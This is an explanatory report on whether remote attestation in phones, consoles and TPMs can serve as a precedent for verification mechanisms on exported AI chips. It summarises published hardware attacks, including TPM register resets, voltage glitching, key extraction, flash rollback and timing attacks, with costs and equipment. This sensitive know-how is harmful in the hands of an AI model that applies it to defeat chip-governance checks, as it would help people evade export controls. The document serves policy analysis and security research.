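# Remote attestation in phones, consoles and anti-cheat as a precedent for governing AI chips

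## What remote attestation is and what AI chip rules would ask of it

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a device sends a distant party a signed statement about its hardware and software, which that party uses to decide whether to trust the device. Banks use it to check phones before a payment app will run, game companies use it to keep modified PCs out of matches, and cloud companies use it to check their own servers. Researchers and some US legislators now want related checks on the chips that train and run AI models, so that a government could learn where an exported chip is or how someone is using it. Phones, consoles and gaming PCs are relevant because, as with AI chips, their owners hold the hardware, and some of them want to defeat the check.

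### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits (32 bytes) for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. So a bank that wants to check whether a phone runs a particular version of an operating system can compare a 32-byte hash from the phone with the one it has on file, instead of copying several gigabytes of software. Engineers call the hash of a piece of software a measurement. A measurement alone doesn't prove what the phone is running, since anyone can compute the hash of the approved software and send that while running something else.

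A digital signature closes part of the gap. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a mathematically linked public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the message (in practice, from its hash), and the recipient uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one bit of the message has changed, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. A valid signature shows only that something with access to the private key signed exactly this message, which may still be false. For attestation, manufacturers therefore put the private key (the attestation key) inside hardware that should never release it and should sign only genuine measurements.

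The recipient also has to know whose public key it has been given. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation. The manufacturer signs one for each device, in effect vouching that the matching private key exists only inside that device. The manufacturer's signing key may have a certificate of its own, signed with a key higher up, and so on to a root key whose public half the recipient already stores. A bank that stores a handful of root keys can therefore check millions of phones it has never dealt with before. But the system then depends on a few signing keys near the top, and anyone who obtains one can issue certificates for devices that do not exist. The remedy is to revoke the key, or declare it untrusted, which also cuts off every genuine device whose certificate depends on it.

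### One attestation from start to finish

The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet standards, published it in 2023. The device, such as a laptop connecting to a bank's server, is the attester. The party that checks the device's statement is the verifier, and the party that acts on the verdict is the relying party. One company is often both verifier and relying party.

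1. The laptop measures its software as it starts. The first code to run sits in read-only memory. It hashes the next program, the bootloader, stores the result where the bootloader cannot alter it, and only then starts the bootloader, which does the same for the operating system. A tampered program therefore cannot supply a clean measurement of itself, because an earlier program measured it before it ran.
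2. The bank's server sends a nonce, a fresh random number. Without it, the owner could record one good answer, install anything at all, and play the recording back for years.
3. Security hardware in the laptop signs the nonce and the measurements together with the attestation key. After that, nobody on the network and no other program on the laptop can edit the measurements without spoiling the signature.
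4. The server checks the signature, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and follows the certificate chain up to a root it knows, looking for revoked keys on the way. This stops an owner from generating a key pair at home and signing for an imaginary laptop.
5. The server compares the measurements with reference values, a list of hashes of approved software. This catches the genuine laptop that runs something else.

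Even if all of that works, two gaps remain. First, a nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements it covers may be old. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may sign values it stored at start-up, so its answer can be valid even if malware arrived an hour later. Second, a valid answer shows that it came from some genuine device, which need not be the one asking for service. In a relay, an owner with one compliant laptop and one modified laptop can pass the bank's challenge to the compliant one and return its answer. Birkholz and colleagues require that evidence be tied to the machine it describes, but their document defines no protocol, so whoever builds the system must work out how to do this.

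### Refusing, reporting and withholding

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that much of the technology already exists. It points to iPhones, which block unauthorised apps; to Google, which remotely checks that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised; and to multiplayer games, which use a TPM, a security component in PCs, to combat cheating. These examples illustrate different functions, and the differences matter a good deal for AI chips.

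The iPhone's restrictions start with secure boot. The boot ROM, which is the first code the chip runs and can't be updated, starts the next stage only if that stage has a valid signature from Apple. Each stage then checks the next in the same way. The phone does these checks itself, so they work without a network connection. Apple decides in advance what may run, and the phone blocks everything else. If an owner gets around the block, nobody else may ever find out.

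Google's remote checks are attestation. Under attestation alone, a server can start with any software, but if the scheme holds, it cannot produce a valid signed statement that it started with something different. Attestation doesn't stop the software from running, so a person or another machine has to read the statement and act on it.

A server can respond to a failed check by withholding service, as a game company does when it keeps a PC out of a match. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer whose server releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the customer's device has attested. How well withholding works depends on how much the device's owner needs what the server provides. An online match runs on the game company's servers, so a cheater who is shut out cannot play. A firm with a diverted AI chip, its own data centre and its own training data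 needs little from the chip's maker, so it could fail every attestation and keep training.

### When the owner is the opponent

Google owns the servers it checks and wants them to pass, so the opponent is an intruder. An intruder working over the network has to find a flaw in the software, can reach only what that software can reach, and may lose access once somebody notices. A console's owner faces none of these limits. With nobody there to raise an alarm, owners can open the case, attach instruments to the wiring between chips, disturb the power supply while the chip starts, and try again if an attempt fails. They can also ruin several units to learn how one works, or keep a device offline so that it never receives security updates.

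This is why Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises while distrusting devices that belong to others. Most work on chip security has assumed that the user is the person to protect. Rules for AI chips reverse that assumption, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting threat model as one in which "the users themselves could be attackers". CNAS likewise counts anyone who tries to get round a mechanism as an adversary, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. It concedes that the commercial versions of these technologies do not typically aim to stop a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware.

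Owners differ in how far they would go to tamper with their chips. The CNAS report separates those who would spend little and are very averse to discovery, those who would spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who would spend heavily and do not care who knows. A listed cloud company in an allied country has much more to lose from being caught than someone who buys a smuggled server under a government that does not mind. Hardware that merely shows signs of having been opened may be enough to deter the cloud company, provided that an inspector checks it. It would not deter the smuggler's customer, so the hardware itself would have to resist tampering.

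### AI chips, export controls and smuggling

AI accelerators are processors built to do the many matrix multiplications needed to train and run neural networks. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. These chips are also concentrated, since a frontier developer may use more than 100,000 of them for its largest systems.

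The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts". In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened them by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents. In November, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened them again. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion, although companies with US headquarters are exempt if the required reports are made. Exporters also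 need a licence where they know that an overseas data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Proof of location would not help to enforce this last requirement, because the chips may be exactly where they were declared to be.

Proof of location would address smuggling. The Justice Department's allegations commonly involve companies that looked legitimate, transit through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the illegal sale of servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. The prosecutors called a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure" in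 the alleged scheme, which involved 130 of the company's flagship B300 servers. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on somebody being able to verify who is using a chip after the sale and detect its diversion through a third country, but don't provide a way to do either.

In late 2026, members of Congress were negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips carry a "chip security mechanism" for detecting illegal diversion. The definition is loose enough that facility inspections, company attestations or location signals sent by the chip could each satisfy it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately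 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. (A company attestation is presumably a firm's own declaration, not a statement signed by a device.) The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could implement them.

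### What the proposals ask of a chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into an AI chip or its board to verify or enforce a rule about the chip's location or use. O'Gara and colleagues note that adding one may sometimes take only a firmware update, not new silicon, if the update can use features chips already have, such as secure boot or a trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to them. Most of the discussion concerns three such mechanisms.

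Location can be checked by timing a chip's attestation responses. Servers at known places send the chip challenges, the chip signs its answers, and the servers use the delay to estimate how far away it is.

A chip with a renewable licence enforces the licence itself. It meters its own work and slows down or stops when the licence runs out, until the manufacturer or a regulator issues another. This resembles secure boot, except that the issuer can also withhold permission to keep running, so a firm with a diverted chip would need the issuer's continued approval to use it fully.

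To prove what workload it ran, a chip would sign measurements of the computation, such as the number of operations in a training run. A developer could then use these measurements to support a report to a regulator without handing over the model or the data.

O'Gara and colleagues also discuss caps on how many chips can connect to one another, which would limit the size of a training cluster.

The signed proofs of location and workload both depend on a private key that the chip's owner cannot read. An owner who extracts the key can load it onto another machine, leave that machine at an approved address to answer the challenges, and take the real chip elsewhere. A licence does not need a secret in the chip in the same way, because the chip only checks someone else's signature. It needs a stored public key, a meter and a shut-off that the owner cannot alter. CNAS judged that current chips have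 some of the necessary security but not all of it. It named adequate hardware security as the main technical challenge and estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could achieve it with 18 months to four years of work.

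## What the comparison claims and how to measure a bypass

### How CNAS uses the precedent

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) came out eleven months after *Secure, Governable Chips* and repeated its examples of iPhones, Google's data centres and games almost word for word, again to show that the necessary functions are already in commercial use. It added defence products and, citing Intel and IBM, operating licences that let a vendor remotely deactivate certain features of a chip. These licences are the closest match to what CNAS proposes for AI chips, although the customers are presumably companies under contract with little reason to attack them.

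The December paper cites Apple's own security guide for the iPhone and Google's documentation for the data centres. For the claim about "many video games", it cites one Ars Technica story from September 2021, which reported that Riot Games would require a TPM and secure boot on Windows 11. These sources are enough to show that the functions exist, but they are weak evidence of how well the functions work, since two are the manufacturers' own descriptions and the third reports a requirement that had yet to take effect.

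CNAS's December paper says developers must "significantly" harden the existing versions against well-resourced attackers. It also notes that Nvidia says the security of its Hopper generation of AI chips is not meant to stop "sophisticated physical attacks."

The full January report has a section called "The Track Record of Similar Technology". In a blog post on the CNAS report and a similar one from the RAND Corporation, Rohlf (2024) says the section has good examples and singles out the iPhone's Secure Enclave as a counter-example that has largely held up, so the other cases are presumably failures. The Secure Enclave is a separate processor in the phone that guards keys, and the December paper calls it "highly reliable", again citing Apple. But we can't tell from the Enclave's record whether iPhones keep out unauthorised apps, because an owner can sometimes jailbreak the phone to install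 them without extracting anything from the Enclave.

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years may not cover protection against a state. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post on timelines, the full report allows four to eight years for such protection.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

Someone who cites the iPhone as a precedent could mean that manufacturers can make such hardware and run it at scale, that it holds against ordinary owners who want to defeat it, or that it holds against a state. CNAS says that manufacturers can make and run it at scale, but denies that today's commercial versions would hold against a state. Its praise of the Secure Enclave comes closest to claiming that the hardware holds against ordinary owners.

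Supporting the claim about scale requires knowing how many devices use the function every day, how much it adds to their cost, and how often it wrongly rejects a compliant device. Phones provide plenty of evidence on the first point, but false positives matter much more in an AI cluster. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a compliance-checking processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects against tampering, and lists rare false positives among the requirements. It notes that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 Nvidia chips, already had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If a check wrongly shut off one device in 100,000 each day, few phone owners would notice, but a training run on 100,000 chips would lose about one chip a day, and each loss could halt the run until engineers restarted it.

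Ordinary motivated owners include hobbyists, people who buy cheats for games, and companies that want to get round a rule on a modest budget. The useful evidence here comes from systems that have spent years in the hands of many people with something to gain from breaking them, along with a count of how many succeeded and what they paid. Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, recalls a 1999 paper he wrote with Adam Shostack about giving people devices that contain secrets they must not learn. The paper was about smart cards, but he considers its lessons general. A design that stopped ordinary owners but failed against a state would be what O'Gara and colleagues call tamper-resistant, meaning that an attack costs more than some relevant attackers can afford, but not all. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker can afford to defeat.

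The consumer record can't establish that a design would hold against a state. A state has little reason to attack a games console, and would be unlikely to publish the result if it did. Better evidence would come from hostile testing in which skilled teams get the design documents, a large supply of chips to destroy, the best laboratory equipment and several years, and then publish what they find. In January 2024, CNAS recommended a programme of such testing, along with a public prize for finding security flaws in current AI chips. Smart-card evaluators already have a scale for grading the results. OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, from an open-source firmware project, uses that scale to describe attackers by their access to the device, proficiency, knowledge of the design and equipment.

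The available evidence does not favour the claim. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as limited. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that, without a major effort that might include replacing millions of chips, checks built into AI chips will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair.

A state can do anything a hobbyist can, so if hobbyists can bypass a design cheaply, a state can too. But a state might take only months to bypass a design that has resisted hobbyists for ten years.

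### What a bypass costs

A class break is a bypass that, once someone finds it, works on every device of a type at little extra cost. A per-device attack needs fresh physical work on each one. Rohlf illustrates the difference with two attacks on a mechanism in an AI chip. If the software contains a flaw that lets an attacker run any code, the same attack works on every chip. If each chip derives its own key from tiny manufacturing variations, and extracting it takes custom equipment, the attacker has to repeat the extraction for every chip. He argues that designers should aim to make the attacker's cost rise at least in proportion to the number of chips.

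The total cost of bypassing n devices is roughly F + cn, where F is the fixed cost of developing the attack and c is the cost per further device. In an invented example, a class break has F = $2 million and c = $10, and a per-device attack has F = $200,000 and c = $4,000. For ten chips, the class break costs about $2 million and the per-device attack $240,000. For 100,000 chips, they cost $3 million and about $400 million. But $400 million is about $4,000 a chip, which a buyer might well pay to unlock a chip worth $30,000. A per-device attack can therefore still succeed, and the value of what it unlocks matters as much as its cost.

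According to Petrie and Aarne, whether attackers can scale up a hardware attack depends on its success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and money each modification takes. The success rate has a large effect if failure ruins the chip. If an attempt costs a, succeeds with probability p, and destroys a chip worth v when it fails, the average cost of each success is (a + (1 − p)v) / p. For example, if an attempt costs $500, the chip is worth $30,000, and 90% of attempts succeed, each success costs about $3,900 on average, most of it for ruined chips. Tamper-responsive hardware, which erases its keys or disables itself when somebody opens it, raises this cost by making failure more likely.

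The number of devices an attacker must compromise depends on their goal. Petrie and Aarne point out that one compromised device may be enough to steal sensitive data, whereas bypassing a licensing scheme might mean modifying thousands or millions.

Some designs try to increase the work needed to bypass each device. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits through each chip, each of which enables essential logic only if it has recently received authorisation. Someone attacking the silicon would presumably have to defeat many of these circuits on every chip. A flaw common to all the circuits, or theft of the key that signs the authorisations, would still be a class break.

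### Measuring a bypass

Cost is only part of a useful description. These seven measures make it possible to compare a console, a phone and an AI chip.

| Measure | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Time to first public break | Time from first sale until someone publicly demonstrates a bypass |
| Share of devices affected | The share on which the bypass works and, separately, the share on which owners use it |
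| Fixed cost | Research, equipment and ruined devices up to the first success |
| Cost per further device | Labour, parts and failed attempts for each device after that |
| Repair by update | Whether new software closes the hole on devices already sold, and whether owners have to install it |
| Detection by the verifier | Whether the verifier can tell a bypassed device from a compliant one |
| Effect on behaviour | How much piracy, cheating or smuggling continued |

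An update can repair most software but not the boot ROM, so a flaw there lasts as long as the device. An update also doesn't help if the attacker already has the attestation key; the verifier then has to revoke the key. Owners who want to keep a bypass will refuse updates if they can. The architecture in CNAS's January report addresses such refusals by blocking any chip that lacks valid, up-to-date firmware, which works only until someone bypasses the block itself.

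Even a careful verifier can have difficulty detecting a bypass. A signature made with a stolen key is valid, so the verifier needs other evidence, such as two machines using the same key at once. Secure boot alone has no verifier that could detect one.

Policymakers ultimately care about the effect on behaviour, which can differ from the technical result. Cheaters may leave a TPM check intact and use a method it does not cover. Conversely, piracy may still be rare on a console with a known bypass if the bypass requires soldering and most owners don't want to go to the trouble.

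### How the public record misleads

Someone who finds a bypass may sell it or use it quietly instead of publishing it, so the time to first public break is only an upper limit on how long the protection held. A state that had defeated the licence on an AI chip would have a particularly good reason to keep quiet, since the manufacturer can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. Manufacturers may not look very hard for flaws themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that, according to academics in hardware security, hardware companies rarely engage leading laboratories to stress-test their products.

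A system can also look secure because few people want to break it. Microsoft's Xbox One went twelve years without a public break, perhaps partly because its owners had little to gain from one. Similarly, customers have had little reason to attack the confidential-computing features on AI chips, which currently protect their own data and models. That would change if the same features controlled whether customers could use the chips, and Rohlf expects adversaries to spend far more on breaking them than anyone spends on jailbreaking an iPhone.

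Laboratory demonstrations can instead make a system look weaker than it is in practice. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky showed that glitching could push a smartcard's security chip out of its secure mode. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, says that an attacker can then recover some of the secret data, such as keys. The demonstration disproved the assumption that a chip in secure mode stays there, but it doesn't establish how many people could repeat the attack, how many chips they would ruin, or whether anyone would find it worth the effort.

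The PlayStation 5 keys that a hacking group obtained in 2021 are a similar case. According to the article Schneier quotes, the keys let the group decrypt the console's firmware, which could help hackers study it and might eventually lead to pirated games. Each of those steps takes further work. It still matters whether a demonstration is a class break, because one success in a laboratory can be enough to defeat every device that depends on the same secret.

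### Covert and overt adversaries

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who want the verifier to keep believing they comply, from overt adversaries, who no longer care about being detected.

In their account, an AI company under domestic regulation is a covert adversary. It can trust only a few employees with the secret because any of them might become a whistleblower, although dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in the modifications that let its cars wrongly pass emissions tests. The company might tamper with a small number of chips and report them as lost. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty could use hundreds of specialists, and if it had helped design the chips, it might have planted a subtle weakness in advance. A state that openly abandons the treaty could assign thousands of experts to find flaws, then exploit them across its entire stock of chips.

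Tamper-evident hardware works against covert adversaries because inspectors need to check only a sample. Suppose a company has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 at random. If they recognise every tampered chip they see, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If the company has tampered with only ten, the chance is about 97%. Inspection can therefore deter tampering on the scale needed for a large training run, but inspectors would probably miss tampering with a few chips to steal one secret.

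Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before an overt adversary can bypass the rules or extract the keys.

Consumer devices face both sorts of adversary. A console owner who never goes online can tamper openly because nobody will inspect the console. Someone who cheats in an online game or runs a banking app on a modified phone has to keep looking compliant to the company's servers. Someone smuggling AI chips has to pass for a legitimate customer until delivery, but after that the final buyer may have no reason to hide. If the chips need a renewable licence, that buyer must either keep deceiving the issuer or defeat the licence on every chip.

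## How PC security chips report what a computer booted, and how they have failed

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) lets a PC attest to which software it booted. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the standard, and current PCs use version 2.0, which dates from 2013. Researchers have been breaking TPMs since at least 2004. They often publish what equipment they used and how long each attack took, which makes the attacks fairly easy to compare.

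### Two keys and a set of registers

A TPM needs two keys for attestation. The manufacturer installs the endorsement key, which is unique to that TPM, and normally supplies a certificate for it. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring firmware, explains that the TPM can't sign its reports with this key, so it generates a separate attestation key. Using a separate key helps privacy, because websites that received signatures from the same permanent key could all recognise the PC.

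A verifier must check that the attestation key is in a genuine TPM and not in a program the owner wrote. It checks the TPM's endorsement certificate, then encrypts a random secret so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can decrypt it. The encrypted message also identifies the attestation key, and a genuine TPM releases the secret only if it holds that key. If the computer returns the right secret, both keys must be in the same TPM. This doesn't establish which computer the TPM belongs to, and on some desktops the TPM is a small module that anyone can unplug.

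A TPM also has at least 24 platform configuration registers, according to *ESAU* (2026), a paper on attesting networked devices. Each register holds one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register, but can only extend it by this rule:

new register = H(old register || H(component))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. The registers that record an ordinary boot start at zero.

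### A boot with three components

Suppose a laptop starts its firmware, then a bootloader, then the kernel of its operating system, and records all three in one register. (Real PCs spread them over several.) If the hashes of the three components are f, b and k, the register takes these values in turn:

- R1 = H(0 || f)
- R2 = H(R1 || b)
- R3 = H(R2 || k)

Suppose the owner installs a modified bootloader with the hash b′. The firmware measures it before running it, so the register already holds R2′ = H(R1 || b′) when the modified bootloader takes control. The bootloader can't restore R2, because the TPM has no command for that. Extending the register with the genuine k gives H(R2′ || k), which differs from R3. Finding a value x such that H(R2′ || x) = R3 would take about 2^256 guesses. The order of measurement also affects the result, since measuring the bootloader before the firmware would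 give H(H(0 || b) || f), which differs from R2.

A wrong value in the register shows that something changed, but not what, so the PC also keeps an event log that lists each component it measured and its hash. The log sits in ordinary memory, where the owner can edit it, but the verifier recomputes the register value from the log and compares it with the one the TPM reports. If the owner changes b′ back to b in the log, the recomputed value is R3, which doesn't match the TPM's.

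The TPM's report, called a quote, covers the registers the verifier asked about and the verifier's nonce. The TPM signs it with the attestation key.

The TPM's record depends on the first code to run, which nothing measures. If owners could alter that code, they could have it record the expected firmware's hash while running different firmware. The TPM could not detect this, because it records whatever hashes the processor sends and cannot inspect the software itself. PC makers therefore try to keep the first code in memory that nobody can rewrite.

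### What a correct quote leaves out

A correct quote describes what the computer booted but not what ran later, a gap that Birkholz and colleagues warned about. Linux can extend the chain by hashing each application as it starts, but the registers don't change if an attacker then takes over the application through a bug.

The measurement may also miss part of the program. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) examined tboot, a widely used program that starts a measured environment on Intel PCs. The hash covered tboot's code and fixed data, but not the data it can change while running, which included pointers to some of its functions. The researchers altered those pointers to make tboot run their own code without changing its hash. They did this on four machines and supplied a patch.

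Some researchers use a register in the security chip to record events after the boot. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) proposes this for Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A monitor adds an entry to the register when it detects signs of an attack, and an attacker who later gains full control of the machine can't remove that entry. This works only if the monitor detects the attack before the attacker gains that control. Proving which workload an AI chip ran would require a similar record of events after the boot, since a training run can last for weeks.

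Verifiers also have trouble knowing which register values to expect. A reply to *Yes for DRM* (excors, 2025), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, points out that a TPM can attest that software is the same as before, but nobody can compute the right hashes in advance for an arbitrary PC. Han and colleagues found that one Lenovo desktop gave a different value from the other machines for the same bootloader, because its firmware marked the end of a boot stage differently. An AI chip maker should find this easier, since it controls the firmware of a small number of chip models.

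### Separate chips and firmware TPMs

PC makers used to fit the TPM as a separate chip, wired to the processor. Most now use a firmware TPM, which is software running on a small security processor inside the main processor or its supporting chips. A separate chip can have its own physical defences, such as a mesh that disables the chip if cut, but an attacker can reach the wires connecting it to the processor. A firmware TPM has no such wires, but it depends on the security of the processor around it and keeps its saved data, encrypted, in a separate flash memory chip on the board.

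In 2010, IDC estimated that as many as 100 million PCs and servers had a TPM (Robertson, 2010, *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*). Windows 11, which requires one, now runs on over a billion devices (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026, *Hello Again*), so manufacturers can clearly make this kind of hardware at scale. But Windows mostly uses the TPM locally, to release the disk's encryption key after a normal boot and to limit guesses at the user's PIN. Some games now use TPMs against cheats, but the number of TPMs doesn't show how many PCs are checked remotely.

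For the same reason, most published attacks involve a thief who wants to read a stolen laptop's disk. An owner trying to deceive a verifier could use many of the same techniques, and would have more time and already know the passwords.

### Resetting the registers

The three-component example assumes that the registers return to zero only when the whole computer restarts and the firmware measures everything again. If an owner can reset the TPM alone, they can boot modified software, clear the registers, and then extend them with the hashes of a normal boot, which the event log lists. The TPM will then sign a false quote, even though nobody has stolen a key or broken the hash function.

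In July 2004, Bernhard Kauer discovered that he could reset an early TPM without restarting the computer. Werling, Zahin and Seifert repeated the attack in *Not Discrete Enough* (2025) on modern separate TPMs in a Lenovo laptop and an ASRock desktop, using $0 to $5 worth of cable and less than ten minutes with each machine. They used the reset to decrypt the disks, but Kauer had already noted that it also breaks remote attestation. Encrypting the traffic between the TPM and the processor does not help, because the attacker controls the software and can send the TPM legitimate commands.

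In 2018, Han and colleagues forged a TPM's record of a normal boot without touching the hardware. When a PC sleeps, it may cut power to the TPM, which should first save the registers that hold this record and restore them when the PC wakes. Under version 1.2 of the standard, a TPM with no saved registers to restore stops working until the computer restarts. Version 2.0 left this case to the PC's firmware without clearly specifying what the firmware should do. Han and colleagues tested six PCs with TPM 2.0, from four manufacturers. Software could reset the registers on all six, and on five it could then replay the values from a normal boot. The replay failed on the sixth only because its firmware had logged events that it never recorded in the TPM, so the replayed values were wrong.

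None of the five machines tested with TPM 1.2 allowed the reset. One Dell model was vulnerable with TPM 2.0 but safe with TPM 1.2, running the same firmware. Some of the same researchers later reported in *BitLeaker*, presented at Black Hat, that the flaw affects firmware TPMs as well as separate chips. Each PC maker had to issue its own firmware update.

### Taking the key out of the hardware

An owner who has the attestation key doesn't need to interfere with the registers at all.

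In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky broke into an Infineon chip from a family that PC makers used for TPMs. The work took about nine months, according to *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010). He used up many chips and needles, and paid $350 an hour for time on an electron microscope. He got past the chip's protective mesh and tapped its internal wiring, which let him read everything it stored, including its keys. He said the method would work on the whole family of chips with the same design, according to CBS News. The Trusted Computing Group called the attack "exceedingly difficult to replicate in a real-world environment" (Help Net Security, *Researcher hacks security encryption chip found on millions of PCs*). Tarnovsky told Wilson that he had spent most of the nine months learning how to do it, and that "once you know what to do, it's not incredibly hard".

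AMD's firmware TPMs were much easier to break. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used glitching, which means disturbing a chip's power at a chosen moment so that it skips or corrupts a step. When an AMD processor starts, its boot ROM checks that the key used to verify the next program is AMD's. The researchers briefly lowered the voltage during this check, which made the processor accept their key and run their code. That gave them a secret unique to the processor that let them decrypt everything the TPM had saved on the flash chip.

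The equipment cost under $200, more than half of it for spring-loaded probes that made soldering unnecessary. After some practice, the researchers needed two to three hours to attack a new device. Once they had a processor's secret, they could repeat the extraction on that machine in about 15 minutes. They confirmed that the attack worked on three systems with AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. Because the flaw is in the boot ROM, only new hardware can fix it. Intel has equipped its own security processor with circuits that detect this kind of disturbance.

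This attack has to be repeated on each device, but it is cheap. If an AI chip were as easy to break, breaking one would take three hours of labour. At $100 an hour, that is $300, or 1% of the price of a $30,000 chip.

Jacob and colleagues preferred separate TPMs for most purposes, partly because they knew of no attack that had exposed everything inside one, although Tarnovsky's appears to have done so. Two years later, Werling, Zahin and Seifert, two of whom had also worked on *faulTPM*, argued for firmware TPMs because attackers can reach a separate chip's wiring with very little equipment. The disagreement partly reflects different goals. A separate chip protects its keys better, while a firmware TPM makes it harder to replay a false boot or read a secret as it crosses the board.

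Reading secrets from the wiring between the TPM and the processor is also cheap. The 2025 paper lists equipment ranging from a microcontroller for about $10 to a professional logic analyser for $1,499. The attack works when the TPM sends the disk key to the processor unencrypted, but it would not expose the attestation key, which never leaves the TPM.

### Restoring old data

The newest attack exploits the flash chip where a firmware TPM stores its data. An owner can't read or alter the encrypted data, but can copy it and restore the old copy later. If the TPM accepts the old copy, it loses everything recorded after the copy was made, including any wrong PIN attempts.

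To prevent this, newer flash chips have a counter that should only go up. The processor increases it when saving and checks it when starting, so an old copy no longer matches. Werling, Prein and colleagues found two ways around the counter. By glitching flash chips from Winbond, the leading supplier, they extracted the key that authenticates the counter in about a second. They also found that AMD's processors did not check that the counter had gone up, so a small board between the processor and the flash chip, using a microcontroller that costs about $5, could suppress the increase.

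On an AMD laptop, this cut the worst-case time to guess a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours. On an Intel laptop, it cut the time for a six-digit disk PIN from 19 years to 20 days. When the researchers simply wrote an old copy back to the flash chip, all of the nine systems tested detected it except two AMD desktops without the counter.

The researchers reported their findings to AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the flash makers and the standards body responsible for the counter. None has committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although Microsoft is raising its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits.

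An operating licence for an AI chip would need a meter that records how much computing the owner has used. If the owner can restore an earlier copy of the meter's data, they can regain allowance they have already used.

### Computing the key from outside

Two other flaws let attackers obtain keys without opening the computer. In 2017 researchers found one, now known as ROCA, in the software that Infineon's chips used to generate RSA keys. An RSA public key is the product of two large secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out what they are. Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which made them far easier to find, so anyone with the public key could compute the private key. *Public disclosure*, from CRoCS, the research centre at Masaryk University that helped discover the flaw, puts the cost of the computing at $40 to $80 for a 1024-bit key and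 $20,000 to $40,000 for the more common 2048-bit key.

The faulty software had been in use since at least 2012. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and put the number of affected devices at tens of millions or more. Software updates fixed the key generator, but owners also had to replace the keys it had already made. Weak keys have an easily recognised structure, so a verifier can test for them and refuse them.

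The other flaw was in the time that TPMs took to sign. ECDSA, a common signature method, uses a fresh secret number k for every signature. If d is the private key, m the message, r a value derived from k, and n a fixed public number, the signature includes

s = k⁻¹(H(m) + d·r) mod n

Everything here except k and d is public, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve for d. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) found that Intel's firmware TPM and a separate chip from STMicroelectronics signed faster when k began with a run of zeros. An attacker who can't read k can therefore use timing to pick out signatures with a short k, and with enough of them can recover d using a standard mathematical technique.

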